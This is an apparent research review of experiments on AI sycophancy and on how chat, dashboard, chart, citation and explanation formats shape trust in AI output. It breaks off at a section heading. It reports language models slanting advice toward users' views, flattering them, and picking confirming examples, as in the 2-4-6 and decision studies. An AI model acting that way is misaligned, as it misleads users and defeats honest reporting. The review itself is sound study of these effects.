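Sun and Wang tested the effects of compliments and agreement separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then took the side of half of the participants, giving only arguments that supported their opinion, and kept presenting both sides to the rest. Within each group, it complimented some participants and kept a neutral, professional tone with the others.

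Participants then rated how much they agreed that the chatbot was artificial, insincere or pretending in order to please. The more they disagreed, the higher its authenticity score. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| Tone | Shifted to the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic when it came with compliments and more authentic when it didn't, and perceived authenticity was linked to trust. "People can often recognize excessive flattery," Sun says in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), but she adds that a shift of opinion in a neutral tone is much harder to detect.

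The experiment is weaker evidence for the first half of that remark than for the second. Participants rated how complimentary and friendly the chatbot had been, giving the complimentary version 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81. This difference is significant but tiny, so few people can have been struck by the compliments, even though they changed how agreement came across. The crossover in the table is also only moderately certain (p = 0.033), with about 56 people in each group. It concerns stated trust, and participants' attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly overall.

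Compliments also strengthened the sense of dealing with someone, from 3.56 to 4.10, which went along with greater trust. A dashboard lacks both that source of trust and the cue that made agreement look insincere. If the model behind it leans toward what the manager hopes for, as models did when users said what they wanted their data to show, she gets agreement in a neutral tone. Sun and Wang's neutral version was still a chatbot, so applying their results to dashboards is an inference.

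Batista and Griffiths show how agreement can mislead people without any praise. They asked 557 people to find the hidden rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. Participants guessed the rule, saw another sequence from an AI agent, guessed again, and repeated this once more. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". For one group, the agent chose sequences that fit each person's guess, such as 8-10-12. In this group, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of a group that saw random sequences of even numbers.

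An unmodified GPT-5.1 did no better, with 5.9% of its users finding the rule. Another agent was instructed to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8% of its users found the rule, so open flattery did no more harm than the ordinary model. The choice of examples misled people, even though every example was true.

The mechanism doesn't depend on vanity or carelessness. A perfectly rational reader goes wrong in the same way if she thinks the examples are a fair sample. Suppose that the manager considers her project equally likely to be on track or in trouble. Any one fact about a project is good news 80% of the time if the project is on track and 40% of the time if it is in trouble. The dashboard shows her three facts, all good. If she takes them for a fair sample, the odds that the project is on track become

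$$\frac{P(\text{on track} \mid \text{facts})}{P(\text{in trouble} \mid \text{facts})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \left(\frac{0.8}{0.4}\right)^3 = 8$$

and she is 89% sure that all is well. But suppose the model picked those facts because she had described the project as healthy. It could have found three pieces of good news about almost any project, so they tell her next to nothing, and she should have stayed at about 50%. Her habit of discounting compliments would not have helped, because there were none to discount.

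### Advice that helps anyway

These findings don't mean that people decide better without AI advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or first chatted with a model, which was either set up to resemble ordinary ChatGPT or instructed to be more sycophantic.

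The ordinary model was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The chats still brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. If people had taken the model's considerations at face value, their choices should have moved further apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed by Conlon and Schwardmann had expected. On tasks with a correct answer, the chats improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

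The second, more sycophantic model raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, and chats with it no longer brought choices closer together, though they did not push them apart either. The balance of arguments was the best predictor of the effect on choices, and flattery was the worst. Similarly, Frantzi and colleagues found that sycophancy in 452 spoken conversations about feminism was linked to how the conversation felt but not to changes of opinion. However, nearly all of these conversations were sycophantic, so there was too little variation to detect an effect easily.

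Conlon and Schwardmann's results conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues partly because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic reply with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chat with no chat. A biased adviser can be worse than a frank one and still better than none, because it raises some considerations that the user had missed. The studies also covered different topics. A model can work out a tax bill from the rules, but in a personal quarrel it has only the user's account.

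Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some sycophancy and allow for it. In a simplified version of their account, a model shifts its advice by *s* in the direction the user favors, and the user corrects for an expected shift of *ŝ*, so that

$$\text{remaining error} = s - \hat{s}$$

With a familiar kind of chatbot, the slant in its advice and people's discount for that slant are about equal and cancel out. The more sycophantic model slanted its advice further than people were used to, and the extra slant influenced them. Participants rated that model as slightly less useful and enjoyable, so they noticed something, but they did not fully correct for it. In signal detection terms, their skepticism suited chatbots in general, but they lacked the discernment to adjust it for a more sycophantic one.

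The same arithmetic shows how a dashboard could mislead a manager who correctly discounts a chatbot's flattery. Suppose a project deserves a score of 61 and the model inflates its scores by 15 points wherever it runs. When the chatbot gives a score of 76, she subtracts 15 points for flattery and gets 61. When the dashboard shows 76, she expects no flattery and believes it, so she takes the project to be "On Target" on Adobe's scale when it is actually "At Risk".

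Whether people would make this mistake depends on how they came to discount flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, chats with AI brought choices together more among people who used AI at least weekly than among others. This is consistent with users learning to discount flattery from experience, although frequent users may differ from others in many ways. The experiment can't show whether they would make the same adjustment for a table of figures, because all the advice was given in a chat window.

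## Experiments that change the interface and keep the content

The manager's chat and her dashboard differ in content as well as format. Experiments can isolate the effect of format by showing different people the same content in different interfaces. An ideal experiment would present the same language model output as a chat, a dashboard and a written report, then count how many right and wrong statements people accept from each. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest experiments either show identical text as a chat and as a page, or compare a chatbot with a dashboard that uses the same data. None of them tests praise, so they measure how much people believe each interface before flattery gives them a reason to doubt it.

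### The same words as a chat and as a page

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,222 people in the United Kingdom were given short answers to general questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. Some read the answers on what looked like an encyclopedia page. Others watched a video of a chatbot typing them out or a voice assistant speaking them. Half of the answers were accurate. The researchers had put two to four errors into each of the others, including contradictions that a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one answer correctly advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises, but said this would keep the wolf from noticing them.

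Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. In both experiments, they rated the conversational versions higher than the encyclopedia page, although the words were the same. Most of the difference came from answers with errors, so the conversational formats narrowed the gap between the ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers, which Anderl and colleagues use as their measure of discernment. The table gives the p-value for the difference in this gap between each pair of formats.

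| Formats compared | Experiment 1 (556 people) | Experiment 2 (666 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant and static page | below 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Typed chat and static page | 0.212 | 0.029 |
| Voice assistant and typed chat | 0.02 | 0.665 |

The evidence against voice is stronger than the evidence against typed chat, which was reliably worse than the page only in experiment 2. But the two experiments don't contradict each other. If the difference was in the same direction in both, as the researchers' account implies, pooling the results gives a p-value of about 0.015. For experiment 2, the researchers dropped a question about the number of bones in the human body because people who received the answer by chat or voice rated the accurate version slightly below the inaccurate one. Dropping it should have made chat look better, but the page's advantage became clearer. The effect is still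 small, since the combination of format and accuracy explained only 2% or 3% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained.

In experiment 1, the formats carried the names of ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia. In experiment 2, half of the participants saw versions without a brand, and this made no difference. Participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy in general than chatbots or voice assistants, so a survey would have wrongly predicted that they would believe the encyclopedia page most.

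Participants reported about the same mental effort in every format, so the chat doesn't seem to have made them lazy. It did give them a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being, rated 3.72 out of 7 for the typed chat and 2.49 for the page in experiment 1. People generally assume that whoever they are talking to is trying to tell the truth, and they may assume the same of a chatbot. Participants who felt more of a presence found the answers more credible, but this is only a correlation. About 7% of the people recruited looked up facts online during the experiments, and this share did not differ reliably between formats. The researchers excluded these people.

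Anderl and colleagues changed the apparent source along with the format. Even without the Wikipedia name, the static page looked like an encyclopedia, which most readers would credit to human editors. The study therefore compared a chatbot with an encyclopedia, and it can't show how people would treat a chatbot's answer presented on a static page.

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues varied the source and the format separately. They gave 1,059 people in Germany accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, telling half that it came from an AI chatbot called ChatAI and half that it came from a human scientist. Within each half, some participants saw the information appear gradually as a chat, with typing indicators, and others saw it all at once under headings. The ChatAI group therefore saw the same information, attributed to the same AI, either as a chat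 or as something close to a short report. This makes the study the closest thing to a direct comparison of genres.

Participants rated the unfolding chat as more objective, more trustworthy and more credible than the static version. The researchers had expected the static version to seem more objective, because it looks more like the work of a machine. The effect on perceived objectivity did not differ reliably between the chatbot and the scientist. Participants also rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot, with averages of 5.64 and 5.11 out of 7.

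The scientist's advantage over the chatbot in perceived objectivity was almost the same as the chat's advantage over the static page, with standardized coefficients of 0.18 and 0.19. A chatbot's answer in a chat should therefore have seemed about as objective as a scientist's on a static page. This counts against the idea that output looks more objective simply because it doesn't look like someone talking. A dashboard could still benefit from hiding its source, because users have no reason to mark it down as AI if its maker doesn't mention a language model.

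Without the animation, the look of a chat may have little effect. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Huschens, Briesch and colleagues showed 606 people images of four short texts on subjects such as malware and the US Senate, laid out like ChatGPT, like Wikipedia or as plain text. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three layouts, and competence ratings were nearly identical. The texts contained no major errors, so the experiment could not have detected the loss of discernment that Anderl and colleagues found.

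The lack of errors can't fully explain why the layouts made no difference, because the sunscreen text was accurate too and people still preferred it as a chat. A more likely explanation is that the images showed the text all at once instead of gradually. Anderl and colleagues also suggest that the images made ChatGPT's conversational nature less noticeable. If gradual display matters, a report tool that shows its draft as the model writes it might gain some of the credibility of a chat, but a dashboard that loads all at once would not.

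Huschens and colleagues also varied who wrote the texts. Half came from Wikipedia and half from ChatGPT. Participants rated ChatGPT's texts as clearer and more engaging than Wikipedia's, read them slightly faster, and considered them just as competent and trustworthy. The researchers pooled the three layouts for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the advantage was the same size in each. But clear prose is part of the text, so it stays when a company moves a model's text from a chat to a report.

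### Chatbots and conventional dashboards

Unlike a page of text, a dashboard lets users look through the data for themselves. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, 20 people, 18 of them with a background in computer science, used both a dashboard and a chatbot running on GPT-4o to answer questions about a simulated factory. With each interface, they did one task that required looking up a fact and one that required a decision, such as which cutting machine would benefit most from switching off automatically when idle. They then said which interface they preferred on several criteria.

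| Question | Chatbot | Dashboard | Both or equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which was more useful? | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Which gave more confidence? | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Which would you use when speed matters? | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| When you need a direct answer? | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| When you need analysis? | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| When you need confidence? | 0 | 18 | 2 |

If people had no preference, the chance that all 18 who picked one interface for confidence would pick the same one is 1 in 131,072. Better results with the dashboard don't explain their choice. The only clear difference in accuracy was on the question about the cutting machines, where people with the chatbot did better (p = 0.030). This is weak evidence, because there were only ten people per interface and it was one of four such comparisons. Several participants had also struggled with the dashboard, including one who zoomed in on a machine and could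 not find the way back.

In interviews, participants said the dashboard let them see the values behind an answer. The chatbot answered quickly, but they could not see how it had reached its answers. Some asked it the same question again to see if the answer would change, and one wanted to know how it retrieved its data before believing it. Participants often relied on the chatbot's answers to complete a task even though they doubted them.

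Conventional software drew this dashboard's charts and tables directly from the factory data, and no language model wrote or selected anything on it. The participants therefore had good reason to trust it more than the chatbot, and their choice is weak evidence of how they would treat a dashboard that a model had filled in. One of the researchers also holds a senior position at Zerynth, which makes the dashboard, and the research team developed the chatbot.

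When Figliè and colleagues gave each of 134 industrial managers only one interface, the unanimous preference did not reappear. As noted earlier, managers with the dashboard were not reliably more willing to act on its output alone. The two results are compatible, because a choice between two tools shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. If all 20 participants in the smaller study had trusted the dashboard only slightly more, nearly all of them could still have chosen it. The managers had no second interface for comparison, and differences in how they used the rating scale could easily have hidden a slight difference in trust.

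The managers were more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard only after checking the output with another analytical tool (p = 0.009). This result remains significant after correction for the three questions asked about reliance. It suggests that some managers treat a chatbot's answer as a claim that needs confirming. That habit would help the project manager in the chat, but she would need it just as much with a dashboard written by a model.

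A manager's accuracy might depend more on the difficulty of the question than on the interface. Figliè and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 100%. Managers with the chatbot averaged 93% on the easiest task and 47% on the hardest, compared with 86% and 50% for those with the dashboard. The chatbot's lead shrank significantly between the two tasks, but the paper is inconsistent about whether its lead on the easiest task was significant. The confidence interval for that difference excludes zero, yet elsewhere the paper describes none of the differences within single tasks as significant. Averaged over all three tasks, neither interface was reliably better.

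### An AI's predictions explained by dashboard and by chat

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which a dashboard presented the work of an AI. In it, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time, after which they could change their decision. A control group saw only the prediction. The other four groups could also explore explanations of it, such as which facts about the applicant had counted most and what change would have reversed the prediction.

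One group found the explanations on a dashboard. Another requested them from a simple chatbot by choosing questions from a menu, and a third used a version of that chatbot that also referred to the reasons participants had given for their own decision. The last group could type any question to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which retrieved the same kinds of explanation and elaborated on them.

The table shows what people did when they initially disagreed with the AI. The right choice was to switch to the AI's answer when the AI was correct and to keep their own when the AI was wrong.

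| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Menu chatbot | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Menu chatbot with feedback | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Every form of explanation made people more likely to abandon a correct judgment, and the GPT-4 chatbot had a significantly larger effect than the dashboard. Chatbot users switched to correct predictions only about as often as dashboard users did. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, and all of them averaged below the 70% they would have scored by accepting every prediction.

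These percentages are more useful for comparing groups than as absolute levels. They are averages across people who each saw only a few cases of each kind. In the control group, people switched in 31% of all disagreements, which is lower than both the 35% for correct predictions and the 43% for wrong ones. The overall figure should lie between the other two, and the discrepancy probably arises because some people had no cases of one kind. Everyone made a first decision before seeing the AI's prediction, so the problem should affect all groups in much the same way.

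The dashboard and the menu chatbot offer the cleanest comparison of formats because both presented the same explanations with little added text. The difference between them, 29% against 23%, was not significant. Overreliance became clearly worse only when a language model could write freely, which changed the content as well as the format. The persuasion may therefore have come from GPT-4's prose, which a written report could also contain. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so this result needs repeating.

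GPT-4's users spent an average of 62 minutes on the experiment, compared with 34 for dashboard users, yet they were worse at naming the facts that had driven the AI's predictions. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand how something works better than they do. An explanation can produce this feeling even when people learn nothing from it.

GPT-4 users gave up a correct answer for a wrong one more often than any other group, but trust questionnaires alone would not have revealed this. The paper's abstract reports higher trust with the conversational interface than with the dashboard, but the detailed results show no significant difference on any trust scale. If anything, GPT-4 users gave slightly lower trust ratings than dashboard users.

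### Why the results seem to clash

People rated identical text as more credible when a chatbot typed it out, but nearly everyone who had used both a chatbot and a dashboard wanted the dashboard when confidence mattered. These results conflict partly because the questions differed. Choosing a tool for situations that require confidence calls for a general opinion. People in the encyclopedia experiments also favored the traditional source in general, even though they rated individual answers as more credible when they came from the chatbot. A manager may sincerely say that she trusts dashboards more than chatbots and still be quicker to accept a particular statement from a chatbot.

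The participants also experienced the chatbot differently. In the experiments with identical text, they watched a recording or looked at an image, and saw only one answer to each question. The people with the factory data could ask again, and some of them saw the answer change. Such inconsistency gives users a reason for doubt unrelated to flattery. They are unlikely to see it on a dashboard that displays a single score, even if the underlying model would have produced a different score on a second attempt.

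The encyclopedia page and the dashboard differed most in what people could check. The page contained the same words as the chat and no further evidence, whereas the dashboard showed the values behind an answer. People may therefore trust a conventional dashboard because it looks like a measuring instrument, because they can trace its figures to the data, or for both reasons. A score written by a language model also looks like a measurement, but the user may have no way to trace it. The interviews suggest that tracing matters more than appearance, but people can be wrong about their own reasons, and no experiment has separated the two effects.

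To separate them, a researcher could show the same model's score in a chat and on a dashboard, with or without the records behind it, and make the score wrong in a known share of cases. All participants would need to know that a language model had produced it. Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that people accept 55% of wrong scores in a chat and 65% on a dashboard, and that each person judges one wrong score. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed for each interface is

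$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.65 \times 0.35\,]}{(0.65 - 0.55)^2} \approx 372$$

The experiment would need fewer participants if each judged several scores. It would also have to include correct scores to measure how well people tell them from wrong ones. If people trust dashboards because they can trace the figures, they should accept fewer wrong scores once they can see that the records are missing, but if a dashboard's appearance is enough to earn their trust, they will keep accepting them.

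## Experiments on numbers, charts, citations and explanations

Comparisons of whole interfaces can't show whether people believe a dashboard because of its figures, its charts, a written rationale or links to records. Other experiments vary one feature at a time, and a few also measure whether the feature helps people catch errors.

### The machine heuristic

One common explanation for why people see machthe output of machines as objective is the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are neutral and precise, so their output must be unbiased. According to *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), a machine-like interface may trigger this heuristic, while a human-like one tends to weaken it. In an experiment that Sundar cites, people rated identical online news stories as better when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them. By this account, a chatbot that compliments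 its user should seem less objective than a table of scores.

The machine heuristic affects only people who believe in it. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, ran an experiment in which 160 people made airline reservations. Participants were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one, but Penn State reports that the type of agent made no difference to people who did not hold the belief. The behavior measured was disclosing private information, and someone who trusts a machine not to steal a card number may still doubt its arithmetic.

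People also hold less flattering beliefs about machines. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a questionnaire from three surveys with 1,129 participants in total. Participants' labels for machines included "fair" and "expert" but also "rigid" and "superfluous". Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, had 291 American adults evaluate a human or an AI fact-checker. Trust depended on how strongly the interface brought to mind both the objectivity of algorithms and their lack of human judgment. A project's health is partly a matter of judgment, so a machine-like score could put some managers off.

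Labeling a source as AI may no longer have much effect by itself. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short factual tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants who endorsed the machine heuristic rated the source as more credible and objective, but the label made no difference overall. A post hoc analysis found an effect only among those who endorsed the heuristic strongly, and that result would need repeating. Greussing and colleagues found that the same text seemed more objective as a chat than as a static page, the reverse of what the heuristic predicts. If dashboards have an advantage, it probably comes from more specific features than their machine-like look.

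### Charts

The best-known claim about charts is that even a trivial one makes people believe a text more. Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University reported this in 2014. In their first experiment, according to The Journalist's Resource, 61 people read about a medication that supposedly reduced the chance of catching a cold. Half of them also saw a bar graph of the effect, which added no new information. According to a Cornell press release on Newswise, 96.6% of people who saw the graph believed the medication worked, compared with 67.7% of the others.

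Those percentages correspond to about 28 of 29 people and 21 of 31. With groups this small, the 29-point difference is uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 11 to 47 points. A second experiment, with 56 people, tested whether the graph persuaded people only because it repeated the claim. A third, with 57, used a chemical formula instead of a graph. Tal and Wansink concluded that graphs and formulas persuade because people associate them with science, and found a larger effect among people with a stronger belief in science.

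Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, considered the alternative explanation that the chart had helped people judge how well the drug worked. They ran four replications with 623 people in total. The text with a chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to improve understanding, though probably only a little. The *Blinded with science* entry in FORRT's catalog of replications lists this as the only attempt to repeat the study and records it as failed.

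Cornell found in 2018 that Wansink had committed scientific misconduct. That is another reason to give the original result little weight, though it doesn't prove that the chart study was faulty. The replications tested only charts, so the claim about formulas still depends on the 57 people in the third experiment.

A trend line beside the manager's score of 87 is therefore unlikely to mislead her just by looking scientific. It could still mislead her if a model plotted only the three weeks in which spending fell. These experiments did not test charts drawn from selected data, because the chart and the text agreed.

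### Precise figures

There is better evidence that precise figures influence people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes research by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues in which volunteers clearly preferred to follow advisers who gave more precise figures, apparently because they took precision as a sign of confidence. Confident advisers can be wrong, and Oppenheimer notes that sports pundits are notorious for excessive precision.

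Zhang and Schwarz (2013) explain the effect through the norms of conversation. People usually speak more precisely when they are more confident, so listeners rely more on precise statements. But in their earlier experiments, precision lost its influence once people had reason to doubt the speaker's expertise, trustworthiness or willingness to cooperate. Zhang and Schwarz argue that the same should apply to precise numbers.

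This suggests one way skepticism toward a chatbot could fail to carry over to a dashboard. If the manager thinks the chatbot is trying to please her, its "health score: 87" should impress her no more than "in good shape". The same exact figure on a dashboard could still influence her, because it doesn't seem to come from a speaker. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction with a language model.

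A whole-number score may also be more precise than the model's judgment. Suppose that the model's health scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, and that two projects would average 84 and 81 over many runs. The dashboard shows one run of each. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, and the chance that the weaker project appears healthier is

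$$P(\text{wrong order}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{-(84-81)}{\sqrt{6^2+6^2}}\right) \approx 0.36$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a given point. (The calculation ignores ties.) A manager who sees 86 and 83 has no way to tell that another run might have reversed them. If the same model had described both projects as "in fairly good shape", she would have been less likely to rank them.

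### Numbers next to words

Numbers on a dashboard can also draw attention away from information given in words. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments, with more than 23,000 participants in total, on choices that involve a trade-off, such as choosing between two workers who are each better in one respect. When only one respect was given as a number, people tended to favor the option that did better on it. The researchers attribute this largely to numbers being easier to compare than descriptions.

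Linda Chang told Knowledge at Wharton that "quantification isn't neutral". In Chicago Booth's example, a patient with terminal cancer can compare treatments more easily by life expectancy than by quality of life. Similarly, a project dashboard might show budget and schedule as scores but mention a supplier's growing unreliability only in a comment. The manager could then worry about the wrong project even if every score were accurate.

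These experiments measured choices, which are closer to reliance than trust ratings are. However, they tested how much weight people give a number, which differs from how readily they believe a false one. A manager might give the budget score too much weight and still notice when it is wrong.

### Explanations for people who build models

Some software adds an explanation so that users can check a result. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied charts that show how much each piece of information contributed to a model's prediction. They observed 11 data scientists working with such charts and surveyed 197 more. Although their work includes finding faults in models, the data scientists often trusted the charts too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

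*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants saw robots that explained their actions in different ways, including one that gave only numbers. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers. People with an AI background associated them with logical, algorithmic reasoning, while people without one tended to think numbers they couldn't interpret were a sign of intelligence. The study measured impressions, so it can't show whether either group would have followed a bad decision.

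### Explanations and sources in a model's answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on language models, which measured both impressions and reliance. The experiment gave 308 people factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. The answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Each person saw all four combinations, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

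The table gives the share of answers that people accepted and the average rating, from 1 to 7, of how well Theta justified its wrong answers. The values of d′ (discernment) and c (skepticism) are calculated from the pooled shares.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Rated justification of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 2.81 |
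| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 5.51 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 | −0.55 | 3.90 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 | −0.79 | 5.44 |

The first two values of d′ are negative because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

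Explanations mainly made people less skeptical. People accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and the small rise in d′ could be due to chance. Explanations also made people less likely to want to follow up. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65.3% said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% when it included one. On a dashboard, a short rationale under the 87 could likewise satisfy the manager when she should be asking for the records.

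Sources improved discernment and barely changed c. With sources, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the effect differed significantly between the two (p = 0.002). But they also rated the justifications for wrong answers more highly when these included sources, and their confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that sources made people more gullible.

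Whether to include an explanation along with sources depends on how reliable the model is. If people kept accepting answers at the rates in the table, providing both would lead to more correct decisions than sources alone whenever the model was right more than about 57% of the time. For every 100 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, leaving out the explanation would lead people to accept about 0.9 fewer wrong answers but reject about 5.9 more right ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did nearly seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. People might behave differently with a more accurate model, and the experiment doesn't show how.

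An explanation can also expose an error by contradicting the answer, which a bare score of 87 cannot do. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is just under half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had such contradictions, and Kim and colleagues had not planted them, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference.

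### Links that nobody opens

All the sources in this experiment were real and relevant, and most were accurate. Commercial systems sometimes cite pages that don't support the answer or don't exist. Kim and colleagues suspect that such sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy, but they did not test this.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested irrelevant sources in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* by attaching zero, one or five citations to a chatbot's answers and making some of the citations random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones, and less trust when they had checked the citations. This is good evidence that a citation can raise stated trust without supporting the answer. The effect of checking is harder to interpret, because people may have checked the answers they already doubted. The study also didn't show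 that random citations make people act on more wrong answers. Reliance can't be inferred from trust ratings, since the two moved in opposite directions in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

Of the 308 people who used Theta, 189 never opened a linked source, although each had four chances. When Theta was wrong, most people who opened a source still ended up with the wrong answer. They ended up with the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the sources offered. Part of this gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open sources.

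Being observed may make people check more. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. The participants' rate of opening sources was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. A product trial in which researchers watch users could therefore overestimate how often people will check a dashboard at work.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, found that people rarely checked references even when their task was to judge accuracy. They gave 12 undergraduates answers from nine commercial systems. The students checked ChatGPT's references most often, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with less accurate references. Twelve students are too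 few for a reliable estimate, but the low rates agree with the larger experiment.

The number of references may also be a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. In July 2025, Ouyang and Narechania asked each system 30 questions five times. DeepSeek-V3 gave an average of 2.1 references, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave exactly ten every time, which they attribute to a fixed setting. A user may mistake those ten links for a sign of thorough research. Newer models have replaced these systems, but any product that always shows a set number of references would have the same problem.

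### Plans written by AI

Before starting work, agents often show a plan listing the steps they intend to take. The plan should let a user catch a misunderstanding early, but she may also trust the approach because the list looks neat. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first answered questions designed to make them think about the plan. Questions about the plan's unstated assumptions reduced overreliance the most, but people found it more helpful to imagine changing a key step.

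Here too, people's opinions didn't match their behavior. A company that asked its customers which kind of plan review they found most useful could choose a less effective one. The study compared ways of reviewing a plan and always showed people a plan, so we can't tell from it whether they accept more bad work with a plan than without one.

### How firm the findings are, and for whom

The finding that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong outputs has the strongest support. It holds for Theta's factual answers and for the loan predictions studied by He and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues cite a large body of earlier work on other AI systems with the same result. Many preregistered experiments show that people give extra weight to quantified attributes, but they all come from one team. Several studies link precision to influence, but they tested human advisers rather than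 language models. The benefit of accurate sources and the appeal of random ones each need an independent replication. The finding that a trivial chart makes claims more persuasive has already failed an independent replication.

Most of these experiments used members of the public, who often lacked the knowledge to test what they saw. The same feature can be useful to someone who has that knowledge. Suppose the dashboard shows "confidence: 0.91" next to the 87. An analyst with access to past projects could check whether roughly nine in ten predictions with a confidence of about 0.91 came true. The manager can't do this, so the confidence figure doesn't help her, and it may make the 87 look more scientific.

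Written explanations pose the same problem less obviously. Nine of the 16 people Kim and colleagues watched took ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this. A model can write a plausible justification for a score it reached some other way, so the rationale under the 87 may have nothing to do with how the model produced the number. The manager would learn more from a link to the overdue tasks and the spending to date, which she knows how to read, but only if she opened it.

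## Experiments on whether distrust spreads between systems

If nothing on the dashboard makes the manager doubt the 87, the most obvious source of her doubt is the chatbot. Researchers have often tested whether people who see one system fail trust another less. Most of these studies used cockpit aids, drones or government algorithms rather than language models, and their results conflict.

### Trust transfer and system-wide trust

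According to trust transfer theory, people judge something new partly by what they already trust, such as a brand, an institution or a familiar technology. The theory comes from research on marketing and online shopping. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models and suggest that trust in the internet, a phone or a search engine may carry over to a chatbot. They cite earlier work in which more trust carried over when the tasks were similar.

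The theory doesn't specify which earlier experience counts. The manager sees the 87 inside project software that she may have used for years, next to dates and budgets that have usually been right. She could carry over her trust in those figures instead of her doubt about the chatbot.

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, ask how a fault in one automated aid affects a person's trust in the other aids they use. Trust is component-specific if the person judges each aid by its own record, and system-wide if they treat the aids as a unit, so that a fault in one lowers their trust in all of them.

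### One faulty aid among several

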